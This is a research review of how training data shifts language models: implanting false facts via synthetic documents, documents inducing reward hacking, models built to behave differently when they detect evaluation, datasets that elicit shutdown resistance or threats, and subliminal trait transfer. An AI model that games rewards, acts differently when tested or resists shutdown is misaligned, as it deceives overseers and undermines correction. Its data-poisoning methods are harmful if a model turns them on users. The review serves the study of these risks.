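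Training on documents about an AI system has three possible effects that are easy to confuse. Suppose a model trains on many articles stating that one company's AI systems cheat on tests. It may come to believe that those systems cheat, it may conclude that it is one of them, and it may cheat. A model can believe that some AI cheats without applying this to itself, and it can call itself a cheat without cheating. It may also start cheating without any belief about itself, if the articles only make cheating seem normal for an AI. The 2023 experiments with fictitious chatbots didn't test the belief about itself, because the prompt told the model which chatbot to be.

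### How researchers make the documents

The usual method is synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on many machine-written documents that treat some claim as true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used it to implant false facts, for example that cakes bake best at 450°F instead of 350°F. Their procedure has eight steps:

1. Write a "universe context", a description several paragraphs long of a world in which the claim is true, with background and consequences.
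2. Have a language model list types of document that could mention the claim, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers.
3. Have it propose specific documents of each type.
4. Have it write the documents in full, at about 500 word fragments each.
5. Have it criticise and revise each one.
6. Put the same short tag at the start of every document, and leave the tag out when calculating the training error.
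7. Mix 40,000 of these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages.
8. Fine-tune a finished chat model on the mixture with LoRA, predicting each next word as in pretraining.

The tag and the web pages keep the model from bringing up the claim in unrelated conversations. Without them, a model trained on a false story about the approval of Relyvrio, a drug for motor neurone disease, may mention the drug when someone asks about careers in health policy. The model can learn to write about the claim when the tag is present and otherwise to mention it only when relevant. A model that keeps mentioning a claim doesn't necessarily believe it more. When Slocum and colleagues told models they had recently learned something false, or something true, the models named the implanted claim about equally often in both cases.

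The documents don't have to look realistic. Making them more consistent with the universe context and more direct about the claim helped much more than realism did, and citing reputable institutions made no difference. Models trained on paraphrases of the universe context answered direct questions about the claim as well as models trained on varied documents, but they used the claim less in related tasks.

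Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) developed an earlier version of the procedure at Anthropic, described in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*. They first reported that the revision step greatly increased belief, but later discovered that a bug had kept the universe context from the model writing the first drafts, so some drafts contradicted it. With the bug fixed, revision helped only modestly. Synthetic documents also taught a model about real events after its training cutoff roughly as well as the same amount of real news text, so the machine-written text doesn't seem to be unusually persuasive.

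### Belief depth

Both teams use "belief" to mean that a model consistently behaves as if a claim were true. Slocum and colleagues use "belief depth" to mean how much an implanted claim works like ordinary knowledge, and they measure it in three ways.

Generality is whether the model uses the claim when nobody asks about it. For the cake claim, the team asked the model to write code for a smart oven, explain safety rules for commercial kitchens, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Robustness is whether the model keeps treating the claim as true when challenged. The team told the model that its recent training included something false and asked it to reason from first principles, asked it to find the errors in a text containing the claim, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns. To test internal representation, they trained a linear probe to separate ordinary true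 statements from false ones and applied it to the implanted claim.

Researchers implanted 24 false claims in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, one at a time. Training on synthetic documents did well on all three measures for most claims. Putting the claim in the prompt also led the model to use it in related tasks, but the model often gave it up under pressure. Directly editing the weights that store a fact performed poorly throughout.

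Blatantly false claims were the main exception. After training on documents stating that gravity follows an inverse cube law, the model used that law in physics problems, but it recognised the law as false when asked to check a text for errors. On most measures, the probability that the original model assigned to a claim explained about 60% of the variation in how deeply the documents implanted it.

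A stricter version of the internal test separated most implanted claims from true ones. The team put 20 false and 20 true facts into the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, then trained probes specifically to tell true from false across these and 20 other topics. The probes missed only the most plausible false claims: all those about events after the model's training cutoff, and three of the five about earlier events. The false claims they caught may still count as believed, because the probes could be detecting a feature of the synthetic documents, such as their using more words that express surprise than ordinary web text does.

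The team put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false, but this reduced belief only in the blatantly false claims. When they instead trained a model on chats in which the system prompt told it to pretend the claim was true, it did not believe the claim once they removed the prompt. They suggest that the model learned the claim only as part of the pretending role. If so, documents about an AI should change a model's normal behaviour only if training connects them to the character it normally plays.

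### Belief across model sizes

Slocum and colleagues found no sign that larger models better resist documents asserting false claims, even though larger models know more that contradicts those claims. They implanted six false claims in models with 1 to 72 billion parameters from the Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 families, and in every family belief stayed flat or rose with size. Belief measured by open questions had little room to rise because it was already near the maximum in small models. It did rise when the model had to choose between the true and false claims, or read a full description of the world under each claim and judge which was more likely. The team attributes this pattern to larger models generalising better from a small amount of fine-tuning data.

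The researchers had refined their method on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, which then showed the strongest belief of the open models, so the rise within the Llama family may partly reflect that refinement. Belief also rose with capability in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series, but the researchers had to use synthetic chats instead of documents for those models, which differ in more than size.

Wang and colleagues found that belief in blatantly false claims was roughly constant from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They then repeated the test in a more controlled comparison, using a series of models with the same architecture and pretraining data that differed only in size. Scores on the two tests that set the true claim against the false one again stayed flat or rose as model size increased.

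These comparisons cover how firmly a model holds a claim, not how widely the claim spreads. In all the tests they ran across model sizes, Slocum and colleagues asked about the claim itself. They didn't report how size affects a model's use of the claim in distant tasks, such as the bakery budget.

One comparison suggests that an implanted belief may even spread less in larger models. In *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts*, a 3-billion-parameter model consistently updated related beliefs to match an implanted one, but it also changed control beliefs that should have stayed the same. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 kept the control beliefs more stable but didn't always update the related ones. This is weak evidence because it compares only two sizes. Still, the smaller model's changes were broader partly because they were less accurate, so the breadth of a change is a poor measure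 of how good the inference is.

Training on more varied data can also broaden the range of claims a model believes, without any change in the model's size. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 to treat whatever claim appeared in a special part of its prompt as its own knowledge. They tested it on claims that were not in its training data. It accepted 9% of them before training, 65% after training on 100 other claims and 86% after training on 10,000. They saw similar trends in two other models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

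### Documents about reward hacking

The cake experiments show that training on documents can change what a model treats as true. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues, January 2025) tested whether it can also change how a model behaves. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. One set of documents described a world in which Anthropic's model Claude tries to maximise its reward and always hacks when it can. The other described a world in which Claude follows the user's intent and never hacks. Neither set contained an example of reward hacking.

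The team trained several pretrained models on one set or the other. One test task asked for a persuasive phone review, and a judge model counted the response as a hack if, for example, it played down reported faults. The prompt included sample conversations in which the assistant behaved well. It also gave the model a scratchpad for its reasoning and told the model that no overseer would read it. The table gives the share of responses showing each behaviour for the two most capable models.

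| | Before | After documents in which Claude hacks | After documents in which Claude never hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking, XL model | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Reward hacking, Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Reasoning about maximising reward, XL model | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Reasoning about maximising reward, Haiku | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

The documents changed behaviour in both directions, although they contained no examples of it. After training on the "never hacks" set, the XL model wrote more about maximising its reward but hacked less (last column), which shows that a model's reasoning and behaviour can change in different directions. Some of the documents in that set stated that following the user's intent is the best way to maximise reward.

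The XL model belongs to an internal Anthropic series labelled by size, with S as the smallest, while Haiku was trained separately. Across the series, training on the documents in which Claude hacks increased reward-seeking reasoning more in larger models, which Hu and colleagues call a clean scaling effect. Reward hacking showed no such trend. It didn't increase at all in the L model, and the team can't explain why. The S model is hard to judge because 10–15% of its responses were off topic both before and after training.

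So larger models were more likely to write as if they had the motive in the documents, but they weren't consistently more likely to act on it. One reason could be that the hacking measure is noisy, since judges had to decide, for example, whether a description used "overly complex or pretentious language". The reasoning measure also has problems. When grading the S model, the judge sometimes counted a recalled fact about reward as reasoning about the current task. If larger models state the documents' ideas more clearly, the judge may also recognise those ideas more easily.

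The later stages of training removed the worst effects. In one test, a model could cheat on programming problems by overwriting the function that checked its answer. Haiku was tested after a short stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct formatting. It attempted this cheat in 0.09% of cases if it had trained on documents in which Claude cheats, compared with 0.02% without synthetic documents. More realistic post-training brought the rate to zero or within error of zero. Weaker effects sometimes remained, such as agreeing more often with the user's politics. The team tested only Haiku for these lasting effects, so it isn't known whether larger models retain more of them.

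An effect can also appear only after later training. Hu and colleagues trained some models on the documents and then as assistants, and these models rarely reasoned about reward afterwards. When the team then used reinforcement learning that rewarded hacking, all the models hacked more, but those trained on the documents in which Claude hacks reasoned about reward much more often than the others. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) similarly reports that after a model trains on documents about a character with two behaviours, fine-tuning on one behaviour can also bring out the other, even if the prompt doesn't identify the character. Earlier training documents could therefore affect how broadly a model generalises from narrow fine-tuning.

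### AI in pretraining data

Hu and colleagues used up to 150 million word fragments of synthetic text and put it all at the end of pretraining, which makes the claims much more prominent than in ordinary data. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran a more realistic test by pretraining 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion word fragments, changing mainly the text about AI. For one model, they removed most of that text, along with stories about other intelligent non-human characters that behave badly. For two others, they kept the ordinary text and added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, about AIs facing difficult situations. The AIs chose the harmful action in one model's documents and the safe action in the other's.

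The models then answered 4,174 two-option questions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The synthetic documents covered the situations in about two thirds of the questions. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful option.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Situations in the synthetic documents | Other situations |
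|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about AIs acting harmfully | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about AIs acting safely | 9% | 6% |

The safe documents had a large effect that carried over to new situations. The harmful ones raised the rate of harmful choices by only 6 points, and only in situations they covered. Random guessing would pick the harmful option 50% of the time, so the model had no real preference for it even after training on those documents. Removing text about AI lowered the rate from 45% to 31%, which is better evidence that ordinary discussion of AI makes models somewhat worse.

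These questions don't separate a belief about AI from a tendency to act on it. The prompt described the model as an AI assistant, and the model chose an option in a hypothetical situation. Tice and colleagues describe the test as measuring the model's predictions of how an AI assistant would behave. In a chat model, such predictions may well guide behaviour, but these models were too weak for tests that require carrying out a harmful plan.

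The effect of the safe documents survived post-training. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on them chose the harmful option 9% of the time, against 34% for the model trained on ordinary data. Surprisingly, the model trained on documents about harmful AIs also did better than the one trained on ordinary data. The team suggests that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to suppress in later training. Adding the safe documents only in the last 1% of pretraining worked nearly as well as including them throughout (15.2% against 13.2% after post-training).

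But the safe documents didn't prevent emergent misalignment in Tice and colleagues' tests. They trained models of only one size, so they didn't determine how the effects of such documents change with scale. Each run took about 20,000 hours of computing time on high-end AI chips, which makes it expensive to train models of several sizes.

Anthropic already uses this kind of training on larger models. In experiments mostly with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, three training steps lowered Claude's rate of misaligned behaviour in unfamiliar test situations: training on documents consistent with the written principles for its behaviour, fine-tuning on good answers to difficult questions, and reinforcement learning.

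### Documents about evaluations

Berglund and colleagues worried that a model might behave differently during a test. In some of the 2026 studies, researchers deliberately build a model that does this so they can practise detecting it.

For *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) wrote 164,470 documents about a fictional company, Guild AI, whose X100 models add a section sign (§) to any answer they give when they believe they are being evaluated. The team trained the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 on these documents, then fine-tuned it on edited responses so that it would keep using the sign but stop discussing evaluations in its reasoning. The table gives the share of answers with the sign under three conditions.

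| Test | No added instruction | Told it is an X100 | Told it is an X100 under evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 90.8% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 60.6% | 63.2% | 83.3% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 0.0% | 5.0% | 94.3% |
| WildChat (real users' chats) | 7.7% | 14.8% | 62.1% |
| Agentic misalignment scenarios | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

The conditions help to show which step is missing when the model doesn't use the sign. On exam questions, it used the sign nine times out of ten without being told that it was an X100, so it was already applying the X100 rule to itself. On harmful requests, telling it that it was an X100 made little difference, but telling it that this was an evaluation raised the rate to 94%, so the missing step was apparently recognising the test. In the agentic scenarios, where the model acts as an office assistant with a temptation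 to misbehave, it almost never used the sign, even when told both that it was an X100 and that this was an evaluation.

However, the documents alone may not have led the model to apply the rule to itself. Later fine-tuning included test questions answered with the sign and ordinary chats answered without it, which would teach the habit directly. Before that stage, the model could already use the sign when it classified a prompt as a test, but it reasoned at length about whether it should.

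Some evidence comes from inside another such model, which Hua and colleagues built from a 49-billion-parameter Llama-based model. Its training documents described a fictional company called Wood Labs that evaluates AI systems. The team then trained the model to add type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, only during evaluations. *The Value Axis* (2026) examined an internal signal that tracks whether a model is on the right track, comparing prompts that mentioned Wood Labs with deployment prompts. The user messages did not mention an evaluation. The difference in the signal was near zero in the original model but reached about 0.7 standard deviations in one layer of the fine-tuned model. The fine-tuned model had therefore connected the company's name with evaluation, but this can't be attributed to the documents alone because the model had also practised behaving differently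 in evaluations.

The fact that a model behaves differently in a test also doesn't show why it does. Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* that some models that seem to be hiding bad goals from testers may be trying to give researchers what they seem to want. A model that adds a section sign when its prompt says it is an X100 under evaluation could be doing the same.

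Baek and colleagues also tested how models recognise evaluations, without any document training. Text written in the style of an AI researcher made every model more likely to say it was in an evaluation, by 13 to 27 percentage points, and the increase did not clearly depend on model size. This hints that recognising a test from its style doesn't require a very large model.

### Which step depends on size?

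In Hu and colleagues' series, model size most clearly affects reasoning about reward. The larger models may have been better at learning what the documents stated about Claude, or more likely to apply those statements to themselves, and the result doesn't show which. The tests on false facts make better learning plausible, since belief in those facts also held steady or rose with size. Neither Hu's series nor the false-fact tests isolate the model's belief about itself.

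Repeating Donnelly and colleagues' comparison across different sizes of one model family could isolate the effect of size on a model's ability to apply a description to itself. Researchers would train each model on the Guild AI documents, without the later practice at using the sign. They would first ask the model what X100 models do, then compare how often it used the sign with and without being told that it was an X100 model. If larger models relied less on being told, that would be direct evidence that size helps. So far, the published evaluation-awareness models trained on documents each come in a single size, as do the models that Tice and colleagues pretrained.

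## Can training on period facts shift a model's whole persona?

Unlike the documents about the X100 models, which stated how those models behave, the data behind a persona shift contains no such description. In the best-known example, from December 2025, Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 only on requests to name a bird species, paired with 208 American bird names from John James Audubon's *The Birds of America* (1838) that people no longer use, such as "Swallow-tailed Hawk". The model then answered questions on other subjects as if it lived in the nineteenth century. The team called such effects weird generalization.

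The same data had a much weaker effect on open-weight models, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) recount in *Homeopathic Learning*. Size could explain this if the full persona appears only in large models, but GPT-4.1 differs from the open models in other ways too. Clarke and colleagues' own experiments suggest that the mix of examples in the training data also matters.

### Old and modern bird names

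Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters and Gemma 3 with 4 billion. In their data, every request answered with an outdated bird name came from a user called Michael. They then added requests from users called James or Alice, answered with names from Audubon's book that are still in use, such as "Sharp-shinned Hawk". After training, they asked each model ten general questions, and a judge model labelled each reply by whether it showed a nineteenth-century persona.

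With 600 old-name examples alone, the persona appeared in at most 10% of replies to Michael. Adding 20,000 modern-name examples, which contained nothing outdated, raised the rate to 71.9% in Qwen and 77.3% in Gemma. The rate stayed low for other users.

Longer training doesn't explain the rise. When the team kept the dataset at 5,000 examples and varied only the mix of old and modern names, the persona was most common at intermediate mixes. It appeared in at most 4.9% of replies when the names were all old or all modern.

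The likely explanation is that the old-name examples are ambiguous by themselves. Each one contains a request for a bird and the name Michael, so the model can fit them by learning to give old bird names whenever someone asks for a bird, which doesn't affect conversations about other topics. Once the examples include James and Alice making the same request and getting modern names, only the name Michael predicts an old one. The model then links Michael with the nineteenth century, and that link carries over to any conversation with him.

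Clarke and colleagues express this idea in a simple regression model. The share of the trait that appears when Michael asks an unrelated question is

L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here nₚ is the number of examples with Michael and the trait, and n_c is the number of contrasting examples with neither. The value q, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the contrasting examples match the others in task and format. The constants a and c represent training's tendency to keep a model close to its original behaviour. They count imaginary examples without the trait, where a is the number containing only the task and c is the number containing only the name. The team assumes that a is much smaller than c, because a name is a small part of the prompt and tying the trait to it requires a bigger change in the model.

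With illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is about 3% for 5,000 trait examples and no contrast. Adding 100,000 perfectly matched contrasting examples raises it to 76%, but any number of unrelated examples (q = 0) leaves it at 3%. The bird experiments follow the same pattern. Adding modern names for the same species as the old ones produced the strongest persona, names of other species produced a weaker one, and general instruction data had no effect.

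The regression model doesn't explain the original result, though. GPT-4.1 took on the persona from old names alone, with no contrasting examples and no Michael. Ordinary examples also don't always strengthen a persona. In another experiment from the December 2025 study, 90 examples were enough to produce a persona in ordinary conversation, and adding 3,000 harmless ones only confined it to prompts with a trigger.

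These results make the weak effect in open models harder to interpret. A model with 4 billion parameters can show the persona in most of its replies, so small models can adopt it. Larger models may need less contrast in the data to do so. If so, the effect would increase steeply with model size in a comparison that used only old names, but might barely change with size in one that used mixed data. Clarke and colleagues tested two small models from different families, which isn't enough to tell whether larger models need less contrast.

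The quality of the persona could also vary with model size, which a yes-or-no judgement would miss. Clarke and colleagues found their judge lenient, so some of the replies they counted may sound only faintly old-fashioned. Small models are also poor at representing the past. In *Chronologic* (2026), a test of this ability, the average dating error was 105 years for Qwen2.5 at 7 billion parameters and 84 years for the chat version at 72 billion. For Kimi K3, a much more capable recent model, it was under 7 years. Fine-tuning on period text significantly improved the 7-billion model. A larger model's persona might therefore be more recognisable only because the model knows more about the period, even if training shifted large and small models equally.

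### Mass-produced side effects

The bird names are a single hand-made example, and until recently researchers knew of only a few dozen datasets with surprising effects like this. Such effects also occur by accident. Ye and colleagues mention a dataset of business skills that Anthropic used in training Claude Opus 4.7, which turned out to make the model more dishonest. In November 2026 they published a method for finding such datasets automatically. They require three things of each dataset:

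- **Elicitation.** Fine-tuning on the dataset must make a chosen behaviour more common. The team asks the fine-tuned model 75 to 96 questions, most of which don't mention the behaviour, and a judge model scores each reply from 0 to 1. The average has to exceed the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the model's base rate.
- **Naturalness.** The dataset should read like ordinary training data for an assistant. A judge model compares datasets in pairs, and the results give each one a rating like a chess player's. A plain list of bird names would do badly.
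- **Surprisingness.** Someone who reads the dataset shouldn't expect the behaviour. The team measures this by how often leading language models, acting as auditors, fail to predict it.

These requirements conflict. The easiest way to make a model show a behaviour is to put examples of it in the data, but this makes the data less natural and the effect easy to predict.

The search used Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters, which is small enough to fine-tune thousands of times. Each candidate dataset had about 150 prompts and responses. One evolutionary method started with short descriptions of possible datasets and had a language model write the data for each. It then kept the descriptions that scored best and made small changes to them for the next round. Another method trained a language model to rewrite ordinary training examples, rewarding each rewrite by how much it pushed the small model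 towards answers that showed the behaviour. Two more methods came from research on subliminal learning.

A long search tends to find datasets that exploit the mistakes of its judge. Ye and colleagues therefore ran the search with a cheap judge and scored the results again with stronger models that had played no part in it. Of 9,119 candidates, 6,575 still raised the behaviour above the base rate. They cover eight behaviours, with at least 517 datasets for each:

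- answering as if in the nineteenth century
- acting distressed
- threatening the user
- resisting shutdown
- recommending self-harm
- giving unsafe answers about drunk driving
- preferring academia
- siding with the Trisolarans, the invading aliens in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*

One of the datasets contains everyday questions unrelated to distress and is rated as natural as real training data. The model fine-tuned on it apologises repeatedly when criticised. For a fifth of the datasets, none of the three auditors picked the intended behaviour from the list of eight.

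### From a small model to larger ones

Ye and colleagues then fine-tuned five other models on every dataset: Llama 3.2 at 1 and 3 billion parameters and Qwen3 at 4, 8 and 14 billion. They counted an effect as transferring to a model if the behaviour rose significantly above that model's base rate.

| Datasets | Transferred to | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All | Qwen3, 14 billion | 82% |
| All | All five models | 72% |
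| Nineteenth-century persona | All five models | 85% |
| Drunk driving | All five models | 55% |
| Effect predicted by the auditors | All five models | 84% |
| Effect missed by every auditor | All five models | 53% |

More than 90% of the datasets also worked on the Llama models, which come from a different developer. Side effects of this kind therefore seem to depend mostly on the data, and one found in a small model will usually appear in a model eight times larger. For safety testing, a laboratory could screen data on a small model with less compute. The screening would be least reliable for the most surprising effects, because they transferred least often.

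The gap between the nineteenth-century persona results and the drunk driving results has no established explanation. Safety training may play a part, because developers train assistants to avoid dangerous advice but have little reason to train them against sounding old-fashioned.

None of this shows that the effects grow with size, because each transfer is scored only as yes or no. Suppose a dataset raises a behaviour from 2% to 12% in the small model. A rise from 2% to 40% in the large model would count as a transfer, but so would a statistically significant rise from 2% to 8%, even though the effect would be smaller than in the small model.

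A further obstacle is that the team kept only datasets that work on Qwen3-1.7B, which excluded any that change only large models. So even if large models were more prone to side effects overall, this collection would tend to show the effects holding steady or weakening as size increased.

The effect may weaken in larger models. Of the 28% of datasets that failed on at least one of the five models, about two thirds failed on the largest. But some of those failures probably have nothing to do with size. Ye and colleagues report that some datasets don't reproduce their effect when the team repeats the fine-tuning, so keeping only the datasets that succeeded the first time will include some that succeeded by luck. The team also used the same training settings for every model, and 150 examples may change a 14-billion-parameter model less than a smaller one.

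To test whether persona shifts grow with model size, researchers would need to choose datasets without reference to any one model and report how large each effect is. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) uses a suitable measure, although it studies personas that give unsafe or flattering answers. The measure is the slope of the relationship between how often a persona appears inside the training domain and how often it appears outside it. Comparing slopes across model sizes would distinguish a model that generalises more widely from one that has just learned its training examples better.

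### Can researchers predict the side effects?

Ye and colleagues also tested whether people can predict what a dataset will do. They recruited 25 machine-learning researchers and dropped four who failed an attention check. Each of the remaining 21 read a selection from 64 datasets and guessed which of the eight behaviours each dataset would produce, spending a median of 2.6 minutes per dataset. Their guesses were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

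Random guessing scores so high because most datasets produce more than one of the eight behaviours, and the team counted any of them as correct. When only the intended behaviour counted, the researchers scored 21%, against 12.5% for chance. They did only slightly better than guessing on either measure. The study is small, but it suggests that reading training data isn't a reliable way to catch side effects.

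GPT-5.6 Sol did much better, at 86%, or 57% when only the intended behaviour counted. Most of the difference comes from resistance to shutdown, which it usually chose when it missed the intended behaviour. In the study, 67% of the datasets produced that resistance. Larger language models weren't consistently better than smaller ones at these predictions.

Ye and colleagues offer an explanation for why two thirds of these varied datasets appeared to give models a desire to survive. Before fine-tuning, the small model often responds to questions about shutdown with a disclaimer or a standard refusal. Fine-tuning on almost anything makes it more likely to answer directly, and some of those answers count as resistance. Part of what looks like broad inference may therefore be a general drop in disclaimers and refusals that has little to do with the content of the data. To rule this out, researchers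 would need a control model fine-tuned on similar data with a different intended effect.

### Sports teams and political opinions

Terry's sports-team experiment includes this kind of control. One copy of the model was trained to name coastal teams and the other to name Southern ones. Both copies shifted in similar ways, so region can't explain the changes they had in common.

Those changes were large. Terry wrote nine political questions in advance, each asking for a rating from 0 to 9, and recorded the probabilities of the model's five most likely answers. On eight of the nine questions, the original model put more than 95% of the probability on a single number. The fine-tuned copies spread theirs much more widely. Both sometimes answered 1 when asked how much they supported gay marriage, while the original almost always answered 9. Both often gave 0 for support of the US immigration enforcement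 agency ICE, while the original gave 5.

To test whether the ratings reflected real opinions, Terry asked the copies 50 times to explain each of their most extreme answers. After rating its support for gay marriage at 1, the Southern copy sometimes defended the number, sometimes said it should have been a 9 and sometimes argued for marriage equality. The coastal copy was less coherent than the Southern one, and one of its explanations for its full support of abortion was "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection". The original model nearly always gave a sensible reason for its ratings.

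The answers here are often inconsistent, which a new political persona wouldn't explain. Some of the shift is probably the loosening that Ye and colleagues describe, and some looks like damage to the model. Terry trained on the very short examples for four epochs at a high learning rate, and suggests that other settings might give a clearer pattern.

The result also doesn't prove that sports teams carry no political signal for the model. Each copy saw teams from only one region, so its data didn't separate the topic of sport from the region of the answers. The same ambiguity kept the persona weak when Clarke and colleagues trained on old bird names alone. A dataset with coastal answers for one user and Southern answers for another might bring out a political difference that two separate datasets could not. The experiment used a single model size, so it can't show the effect of scale.

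### A persona from the prompt alone

In 2026, Berczi, Kim and colleagues showed that a few facts in the prompt can have a similar effect to fine-tuning. They gave the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 questions and answers about Adolf Hitler's life, such as where he was born, written in the first person and without his name. Each fact was harmless by itself. They then asked the model for its name, birthplace, birth year and parents' names.

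Half of the replies matched Hitler with about six facts in the prompt, and nearly all did with 15. The rise followed an S-shaped curve, with little change at first and then a rapid switch. The team explains this in Bayesian terms, as evidence accumulating for one character over another.

The persona extended beyond biography. Berczi and colleagues asked five questions on other subjects, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and had a judge model score how good the values in the answers were, from 0 to 100. The average score fell from about 92 to 53 after roughly ten facts, although the facts covered things like favourite music and daily habits. On a wider set of 38 questions, it fell only from about 91 to 74. Many of those questions, especially the ones about AI and society, were unlikely to bring out the persona.

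The team could also confine the persona to certain prompts. They put tags around the facts about Hitler and mixed in an equal number of untagged answers from an ordinary AI assistant. The model then answered as Hitler when a question had the tags and stayed closer to its usual answers when it didn't. Tagging the ordinary answers instead reversed the pattern. The tags work like the name Michael in the bird experiments, but within a single prompt and without changing any weights.

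Even with 90 examples in the prompt, the bird names produced essentially no persona shift, and neither did two other datasets from the December 2025 study, about German cities and Israeli dishes. Berczi and colleagues suggest that a prompt can bring out only a character that pretraining data describes often and consistently, such as Hitler, which rules out "someone in the nineteenth century who names birds". Fine-tuning may be able to build a vaguer persona because it passes over the data many times and changes the model itself.

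More fine-tuning also makes a persona harder to remove. The team trained GPT-4.1 on 90 facts about Hitler, then tried to restore the normal assistant by putting ordinary AI answers in the prompt. After two passes through the training data, the model identified as Hitler 71% of the time, and the ordinary answers recovered 68% of the lost alignment score. After five passes, the model identified as Hitler 99% of the time, and the ordinary answers recovered only 14% of the lost score.

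Berczi and colleagues compared three open models on the Hitler facts. Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) switched after the fewest facts, Qwen3-Next (80 billion) needed more, and GPT-OSS (120 billion) was the least affected. GPT-OSS is the largest by total parameters, but Llama is by far the largest by parameters used for each word fragment. Llama uses all 70 billion, while Qwen3-Next and GPT-OSS are mixture-of-experts models that use only about 3 and 5 billion. The models also come from three developers with different training methods, so this comparison can't support a size trend in either direction.

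Which model is more susceptible depends on the persona. GPT-4.1 resisted the Hitler persona more than Llama did, and its alignment score fell only to between 70 and 80. It was much more susceptible to a persona based on the *Terminator* films, in which the robot is a killer in 1984 and a protector in 1995. With a prompt set in 1984, about 44% of GPT-4.1's replies matched the killer after one example, compared with about 30% of Llama's after 32 examples.

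## Do traits pass through unrelated data more easily in larger models?

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed in *Subliminal Learning* that a model can pick up another model's trait from data with no visible connection to that trait. They call this effect subliminal learning. It matters because companies often train models on the outputs of other models, and filter those outputs to remove anything they don't want the new model to learn.

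In subliminal learning, the model being trained doesn't have to infer anything from the data, unlike the model that identified Paris from a list of distances. So even if larger models are better at abstract inference, they may not be more prone to subliminal learning.

### The owl experiment

The main experiment has five steps:

1. Give a model a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation) saying that it loves owls. This copy is the teacher.
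2. Ask the teacher to continue thousands of short sequences of random numbers.
3. Discard every reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining sequences, without the owl instructions.
5. Ask the student for its favourite animal, in many different wordings.

GPT-4.1 students named their teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students whose teacher had no favourite, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a press summary of the version *Nature* published in April 2026. The control students also trained on numbers, so the number format can't explain the difference.

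Cloud and colleagues got similar results with computer code and with written reasoning about maths problems. A misaligned teacher also passed on its misalignment through numbers, even after the team removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The researchers also read many examples themselves and used language models to look for the hidden traits, but neither method reliably found them.

The effect depends on which model is trained on the numbers, which is the best evidence that they carry no ordinary meaning. Sequences from GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest GPT-4.1 model, passed traits to another copy of nano but not to Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o could pass traits to each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same starting point.

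### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues proved that if a student starts from the same parameters as its teacher did, one small enough training step on the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the inputs are.

Suppose training has moved the teacher's parameters by a small amount Δ_T from the shared starting point. The student now takes one step to bring its outputs closer to the teacher's on some set of inputs. Let J be the matrix that describes how the outputs on those inputs respond to small changes in the parameters. The two models' outputs then differ by about JΔ_T. If the student minimises the squared difference, with learning rate η, its step is

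Δ_S = η JᵀJ Δ_T

and the overlap between the student's step and the teacher's change is

Δ_S · Δ_T = η ‖JΔ_T‖²

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher. If the teacher's change came from a small training step towards liking owls, the student's step also moves it towards liking owls or, at worst, has no effect. If the two models have different starting points, they respond differently to parameter changes, so the overlap is no longer a squared length and the guarantee doesn't hold.

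Traits can pass through unrelated data even in a small image classifier. The teacher network learns to recognise handwritten digits, but it also has three extra, untrained outputs. A student with the same starting parameters is trained only to copy those three outputs on images of random noise, yet it learns to classify digits without ever seeing one.

The theorem covers much less than the language-model experiments. It describes a single small step, while real fine-tuning takes hundreds or thousands of steps. It also doesn't strictly apply to the owl experiment, because a teacher that gets its trait from a prompt has the same parameters as the student, so Δ_T is zero. The argument holds for any number of parameters, so it doesn't predict a stronger or weaker effect in larger models.

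### The dispute over LoRA

In 2026, researchers disagreed about whether subliminal learning occurs only with LoRA. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on 10,000 number sequences for each of several animals. Transfer was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks and weak at low and high ranks. It peaked at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles, owls and wolves. There was no transfer for dolphins at any rank, or for any animal with full fine-tuning.

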